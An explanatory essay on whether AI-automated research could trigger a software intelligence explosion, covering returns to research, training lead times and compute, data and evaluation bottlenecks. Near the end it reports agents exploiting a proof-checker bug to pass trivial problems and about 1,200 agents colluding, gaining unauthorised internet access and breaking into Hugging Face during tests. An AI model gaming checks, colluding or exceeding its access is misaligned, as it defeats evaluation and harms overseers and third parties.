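Researchers can use improved software almost immediately, according to Chan and colleagues, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI already helps design chips, but even if the design is finished sooner, a factory still has to make them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year of lead time. If so, a trillion-dollar computing cluster expected around 2030 on current trends would arrive around 2035.

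The supply of hardware can grow quickly despite these long cycles. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. That figure measures growth in the supply of chips, but each new factory or chip design can still take years.

Coding, debugging and running experiments are the parts of a round that have shortened most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. In a recurring test, models speed up code that trains a small AI system. Their average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But people still choose most research directions, and Anthropic expects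 human review to become the bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people can check it.

Such gains shorten a whole round much less than they shorten the steps they apply to. If a round takes nine months of research followed by three months of training, making the research ten times as fast cuts the round from 12 months to 3.9, and making it a hundred times as fast cuts the round only to 3.1. Any further large reduction has to come from shortening the training.

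### Shortening or avoiding the training run

Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to train a better model in the same time, train an equally good one sooner, or do some of both. In one of Forethought's examples, developers with a 30-fold gain use a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more capable.

Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. In its median case, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to halve the length of the training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling in its speed takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme case where one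 efficiency doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two. Both results assume that developers can spread a run across enough chips to finish it sooner.

The note's simulations give delays of more than 20%. In one, progress would reach infinity five months after full automation if better software took effect at once. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and ten months if it lasts 30. These delays are longer because the simulations start with long runs even though research has already become much faster, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as automation advances. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether automation arrives suddenly.

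Forethought argues that training time could approach zero as long as each run can be somewhat shorter than the last. That is not enough for a singularity under Ord's theorem, because rounds of 1/n years also shrink towards zero but add up to an infinite amount of time. Ord also expects training time to stop falling at some minimum. This undermines the simulated dates at which progress becomes infinite, but not Forethought's broader claim that progress could become extremely fast. If the minimum were a day, developers could still train hundreds of successive models in a year.

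Developers might also avoid full training runs. Forethought's suggestions include better scaffolds and prompts, short rounds of fine-tuning, and direct changes to parts of an existing model. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly through post-training. Ord doubts that the fastest loops can go far alone. He thinks a model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may make some gains, but he expects them to run out quickly if the model itself never changes. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far shorter training or repeated post-training can go.

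### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might pass through four phases if the time each round of improvement takes falls a long way but can't reach zero. Suppose each round doubles capability and takes a year when people do the research. Capability then grows exponentially, doubling every year.

In the second phase, AI takes over more of the research and each round takes 20% less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. If the rounds kept shortening at this rate, capability would become infinite five years after the start of the last year-long round.

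Suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach that minimum after four years and eight months, when capability has risen about 4,000-fold. In the third phase, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed, with capability doubling every month. At the five-year mark, when capability would have become infinite if the rounds had kept shrinking, it has risen about 65,000-fold. In the fourth phase, growth levels off as capability nears some ceiling.

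The exponential third phase depends on each round multiplying capability by a constant factor, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would rise in a straight line once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

Even the third phase could be very hard for a society to live through. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community a hundred times as large as that of 1985 and asked his readers to picture relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. Ord thinks that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would create many of the dangers of an explosion, because each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

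## Whether automated research outruns diminishing returns

In Ord's example, every round doubled capability, no matter how many doublings had come before. In most fields, though, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Once AI does the research, better AI supplies more of that work. Progress speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

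### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this process in 1995. It can explain why economies grew at a steady rate during the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose exponentially. Applied to AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a scaling constant.

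The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add. Doubling their number doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate and makes the role of β clearer:

(1/A)·dA/dt = δ·L^λ / A^β

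If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves that percentage. To keep growth steady, L has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. If r is 1, the number of researchers has to double for every doubling of efficiency. If r is 2, 41% more researchers are enough, and if r is 0.5, it takes four times as many. Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree when research effort grows exponentially.

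### When AI supplies the labour

Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips with computing power K. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so K·A takes the place of L:

dA/dt = δ·K^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law dA/dt = k·A^p again, with k = δ·K^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which for positive β is also when r is above 1. If r is above 1, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is lower, the percentage growth rate falls.

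Replacing L with K·A is safest for improvements that make AI models cheaper to run. Improvements in training mostly produce better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that both kinds of improvement raise research labour proportionally, but call this assumption "potentially questionable" for training.

Papers use r for both the returns to research and the growth exponent p, so a reader has to check which one an author means. They are related by p − 1 = β·(r − 1), and generally differ unless β is 1. For example, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.5 and p = 1.25, while λ = 3 and β = 2 give the same r but p = 2. Growth accelerates in both cases, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the previous one in the first case and half as long in the second.

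Forethought illustrates the threshold with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months if the pattern continues. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

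Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month once AI can do all AI research. Each later doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before, but software would still become 32 times as efficient in ten months. Forethought thinks this might roughly match today's yearly growth in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined.

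### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because the equation also applies to human labour. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought applies this method to algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for problems with large datasets has improved by 28% a year, while the number of people trained or employed as programmers in the United States has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought warns that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

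Forethought also gathered estimates for individual fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over the long run | about 7 |

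Forethought gives the most weight to the estimate for computer vision, which has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It argues that r for AI should be higher because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency, each of which might double r. Its best guess is therefore between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would no longer be growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and they change r by more than the gap between a typical estimate and 1.

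*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field per year, and measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly the field's software had become more efficient. They then fitted λ and β to these data using Bayesian inference. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

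Papers are a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on ideas from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision research. If effort in neighbouring fields grew more slowly, the count overstates the growth in total effort and makes r look too low. The data on progress are also weak. Ho and Whitfill had only average growth rates, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

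An alternative method uses OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field rose about threefold. When computing is counted as a research input and given two-thirds of the weight, the central estimate of r is about 0.96, just below 1.

After automation, the number of AI researchers could rise quickly while the computing power for their experiments stayed fixed. Under one common assumption about how well labour can substitute for experiments, Ho and Whitfill find that this cuts the effective r to a third of its estimated value. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.63. Whether experiments limit progress that much is one of the main disputes about automated research.

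Chan and colleagues point out that computing power and software improved together in the historical data. Some software improvements help only in large training runs, so estimates of r may be too high because they attribute to researchers gains that more computing power made possible. The estimates could also be too low, because a better researcher may accomplish more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill similarly say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little impact on the world.

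### A tenfold pace in 18 months

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays at these central values and nothing else gets in the way, AI software will improve ten times as fast as it does today about a year and a half after full automation. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

They average the results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of A then raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The growth rate is ten times as high after 8.5 doublings, when software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on the recent pace of progress in training efficiency, and add up nine doublings:

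4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The exact solution of the growth law also gives 17 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is the doubling time at the initial growth rate, the first doubling is a little shorter and the solution gives 15 months. In either case the equation reaches infinity less than two months later, because the pace always reaches tenfold when 90% of the time to the singularity has passed. The calculation therefore relies on the equation until shortly before it must fail.

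The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. With β kept at 1.01 in the 15-month version, the answer is 29 months if r is 1.2 and about six months if r is 1.9. If r is below 1, the pace never increases.

The time needed to reach a tenfold pace also depends on λ, and 1.40 is a surprisingly high value. It implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the forces that slow research. With the same r, reaching a tenfold pace takes 21 months if λ is 1 and three and a half years if λ is 0.5.

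The calculation may also be too conservative, because it assumes that fully automated research starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens for a task that takes a researcher one day. If AI matched top researchers and needed no more computing power to run than it does today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for uncertainty, the figure is between 2 million and 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of people to do this work.

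Millions of automated researchers might speed up research immediately. Forethought's rough estimate is that software's doubling time would fall to a month or two. Starting from a doubling time of one month, with the same exponent, software would improve at ten times today's pace after two more months. But this initial speedup depends on the researchers finding useful work to do in parallel, which Trammell doubts.

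### The strength of the loop today

The condition r > 1 applies to fully automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition that also covers the present, when people and AI work together. When this condition is met, AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

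They represent the process as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Software efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better software makes AI more capable, so AI contributes more to research. The strength of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1% more efficient software makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% increase in capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the loop's strength is 0.6.

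Progress accelerates if the elasticities of all the feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the Jones equation with full automation, past discoveries contribute 1 − β and AI labour contributes λ. The total, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent p.

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into quantities that are easier to measure:

r × a × b > 1

Here a is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and b is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. If both are 1, the condition reduces to r > 1.

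They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year and that research inputs also roughly triple, so r is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since the index is roughly logarithmic in computing power, they treat capability as the exponential of the score. On that scale b is about 6.5, so tenfold growth in effective compute adds about 15 points. The threshold for a is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

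Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

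The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's effect on research matches that share, research productivity grows with the cube root of labour, so a fourfold gain in labour raises it 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

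But the threshold is no more certain. If r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to 8%, and an effect of 9% would be enough. The threshold would fall to about 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, because companies use much more AI in their research. That would lower r and raise the threshold.

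The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, meeting the target of 15% per point would require AI to make research about seven times as productive every year. An effect of 9% per point would make it about 3.3 times as productive every year.

Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were too weak to be useful in research. An average over 16 points therefore probably understates the value of the latest one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company finds them much more useful than before.

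There is also evidence that automated research quickly runs into diminishing returns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which people already compete publicly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the agents as soon using up the easy improvements.

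If AI helps with only some parts of the work, progress may speed up only briefly. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that process needs, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Research may also accelerate without much effect outside the laboratory, because the skills that make algorithms more efficient may not be the most useful in other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

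### What the companies measure

In 2026, the leading companies began publishing figures on the automation of their own research. The figures show a rapid change in how researchers work, but they don't directly measure the effect per capability point, which is required for the calculation.

Some measures of automated research track how much AI researchers use. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top 10% of users more than $7,000. By November, the top researchers were using $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent left on for 24 hours counts as three workdays whatever it achieves. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s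 AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Success rates give a better idea of what the agents accomplish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

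Researchers chose which tasks to give to an agent, so these tasks may not be typical of research as a whole. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. It also found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Anthropic's figure for the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, 26% by August, is closer to a measure of overall automation. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. It would go twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%, so the same increase in automation adds much more speed when most of the work is already automated. This is one reason to expect the effect of each capability point to keep rising.

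Code output has grown even faster. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, because AI may simply write longer programs. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so better agents may account for only part of the increase.

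Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which is harder to automate than coding, by comparing its models' choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The test covers individual decisions, not the choice of a research programme. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and people set the research priorities.

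OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure how much more research people get done with a more capable model. They also ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour. No company has yet released the necessary figures on AI labour.

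### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This would require very fast growth to continue for a long time, and he doubts that returns to research could stay high enough to sustain it. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered.

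One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are the usual example of fast technological progress, but by the 2010s it took about 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as in the early 1970s. He expects AI research to become harder in the same way. He also argues that large improvements in the inputs to intelligence produce much smaller improvements in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

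The history of chips supports Thorstad's premise but not his conclusion. Research effort rose 18-fold over some four decades, or about 7% a year. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is more than 40% a year, or about 35% at the continuously compounded rate economists usually use. Dividing 35% by 7% gives an r of about 5, the same as Forethought's estimate for AI chips. If chips had done the research themselves, and their research labour had grown in proportion to their density, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Thorstad needs to show that ideas in AI get harder to find faster than AI labour grows. His best evidence would be the lower estimates of r, especially those that allow for a fixed supply of computing power.

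The argument from linear gains is also incomplete. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues already assumes that scores rise linearly while computing power grows exponentially, and progress can still sustain itself if each extra point makes AI sufficiently better at research. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether a point adds 3%, 9% or 15% more research.

Thorstad's demand for better evidence is harder to answer. Most of the intervals for r include 1, and the Jones model has been tested mainly on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, not on a research workforce that multiplies within months. This is a good reason not to be confident that an explosion will happen, but a weaker objection to Chan and colleagues, who argue only that one is possible and serious enough to prepare for. Their tenfold pace also requires r to stay above 1 for only eight or nine doublings, not indefinitely.

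Both sides accept that the returns must eventually fall. Forethought expects r to reach zero at the physical limits of what software can do on a fixed set of chips. Progress would begin to slow earlier, once r fell below 1. Forethought sees no good reason to think those limits lie just above human ability, because evolution need not have produced the best possible mind and today's training methods use far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood.

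## What slows progress and where it stops

AI research could have high returns and still stall because something else runs short, such as chips for experiments, data, money or political consent. Some of these shortages might last months and others decades. Even without these shortages, progress would face physical limits that research cannot remove.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

If AI did 90% of the research instantly, the work left to people would still limit the speed-up to tenfold. When some tasks become far more productive, the tasks that don't improve determine the overall pace, which economists call the Baumol effect.

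In the Jones model, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is how much output it produces on them per unit of computing power. If an AI learns to diagnose failed training runs, its capability rises. If a later version does the same job with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Doing the job better also counts as efficiency, because he treats quality and savings in computing power within a task as interchangeable.

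Research output replaces research labour in the Jones equation, and A now stands for the overall level of AI technology. A fixed number of people, L, and a fixed stock of chips do the research. As A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and efficiency grows in proportion to A^η. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another.

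If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can't exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), however many AI workers the chips can run. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the people would produce without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 130,000× |

Tadepalli's central value, 0.61, comes from an Epoch AI model of automation. With either value, efficiency gains eventually stop helping unless AI also learns new tasks. Learning new tasks isn't enough by itself either, because without efficiency gains the chips can run only a fixed number of AI workers, and each newly automated task spreads them more thinly.

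A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the returns to research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

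Both returns can be estimated from growth rates. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen, and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. Capability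 returns are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding. The central estimates thus satisfy both conditions, but the margin on efficiency is tiny, and both 95% intervals include values below 1. They run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much of the research.

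A more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold. One, based on the prices of openly available models, is that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, is about 9% a year.

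The capability estimate is probably less reliable than its size suggests. It depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. The central value comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which may not resemble a researcher's working week. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals. The method also assumes that AI masters shorter tasks before longer ones, but choosing a research direction may take an expert ten minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

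The model can represent an AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency on that task. It also does not describe fully automated research, which some forecasters expect within a few years. Its largest omission is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a similar framework for research in general, from cancer drugs to software design. He finds that AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks, so the same AI could transform one field and barely affect another.

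### Computing power for experiments

An AI company tests a new training method by running it, which takes chips. A million automated researchers with no more chips than today's staff might spend most of their time waiting for them. But they might also think harder about which experiments to run and learn as much from fewer of them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion requires only that returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, research effort approaches a maximum set by the supply of chips, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next so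 much easier that even a fixed team of people would produce an explosion, which they consider implausible.

Companies' purchases provide evidence about this elasticity. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily substitute computing for staff will buy much more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are easy substitutes. When they count experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

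The answers differ because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth of its earlier level while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. In the basic model, which uses the price of computing, companies seem to have switched from staff to a cheaper input. In the other model, which uses the cost of frontier experiments, they seem to have kept buying an input whose price was rising faster than wages, as buyers do when they have no substitute.

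The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, a ratio of one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments is constant, although the second model is supposed to explain how companies chose that number. The basic model's estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are measured. With a different measure, it drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

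Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues note that small runs may reveal little about what works at the frontier, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

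There is now some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the benchmark.

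The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of their runs cost about 30 times as much. Among leading models, this advantage had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, choosing experiments better has much the same effect as having more chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments run one after another, so a factor of two means the work takes half as long on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half the hardware could finish the work in the original time.

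The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends are possible because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better approach can reach the expert's final score much sooner. Still, the difference suggests that AI has become much faster at finding good solutions but has not sped up as much at finding better ones.

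Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the problems may not have required it. The experts were better at recognising chance results. The strongest ones measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

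More thinking can also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 reason at length while each experiment ran, it used its computing 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more. It began to predict results and to specify when it would abandon an experiment. The interval for the gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement, but a software explosion with fixed chips would depend on this kind of substitution.

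They also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automated research might speed up AI progress. This raised the model's probability that better research judgement alone leads to a singularity from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that ten months of improvement on problems that use one chip and have quick, reliable scores will carry over to research on thousands of chips.

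### Data and evaluation

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress from AGI to ASI, and name a force that could counter each. The frictions include diminishing returns to research and shortages that could hold back even a very productive research workforce.

The amount of text companies use for training is growing faster than people write new text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI can generate unlimited text, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse.

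Extra computing can improve a model's output before it is used for training. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, worked this way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training on those improved the network's next suggestions. A language model can likewise make many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones. Simulations can also supply training data, and more computing power can produce more of it. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

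These methods need a quick way to recognise success. Mathematics and programming have one, and so does much AI research, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Chan and colleagues expect feedback to be slower and more expensive in fields such as biology. A shortage of data might therefore slow AI's improvement at medicine more than its improvement at AI research.

Success gets harder to recognise once AI is more capable than its judges. People can't compare a superhuman solution with a human one, and checking it themselves may take too long. Flawed tests can also teach AI the wrong behaviour. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some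 agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

A similar failure happened outside a simulation. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately but instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A score obtained this way is a poor measure of the ability being tested.

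*TasteVal* gives a rough idea of how much clear scoring matters. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's computing efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts, unlike the models, had worked with the scores available. The models still made progress, and Opus 5.0 often built its own test from public data similar to what it expected to face.

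AI can help write new tests, find errors in them and monitor agents for cheating. The alternative is to judge AI by open-ended achievements such as scientific discoveries, which are harder to fake but rare. Genewein and colleagues consider fast, general and safe tests for superhuman systems an unsolved problem. This friction could be harder to overcome than a shortage of data, because extra computing power produces more answers without showing which are right.

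### Money, energy and deliberate slowdown

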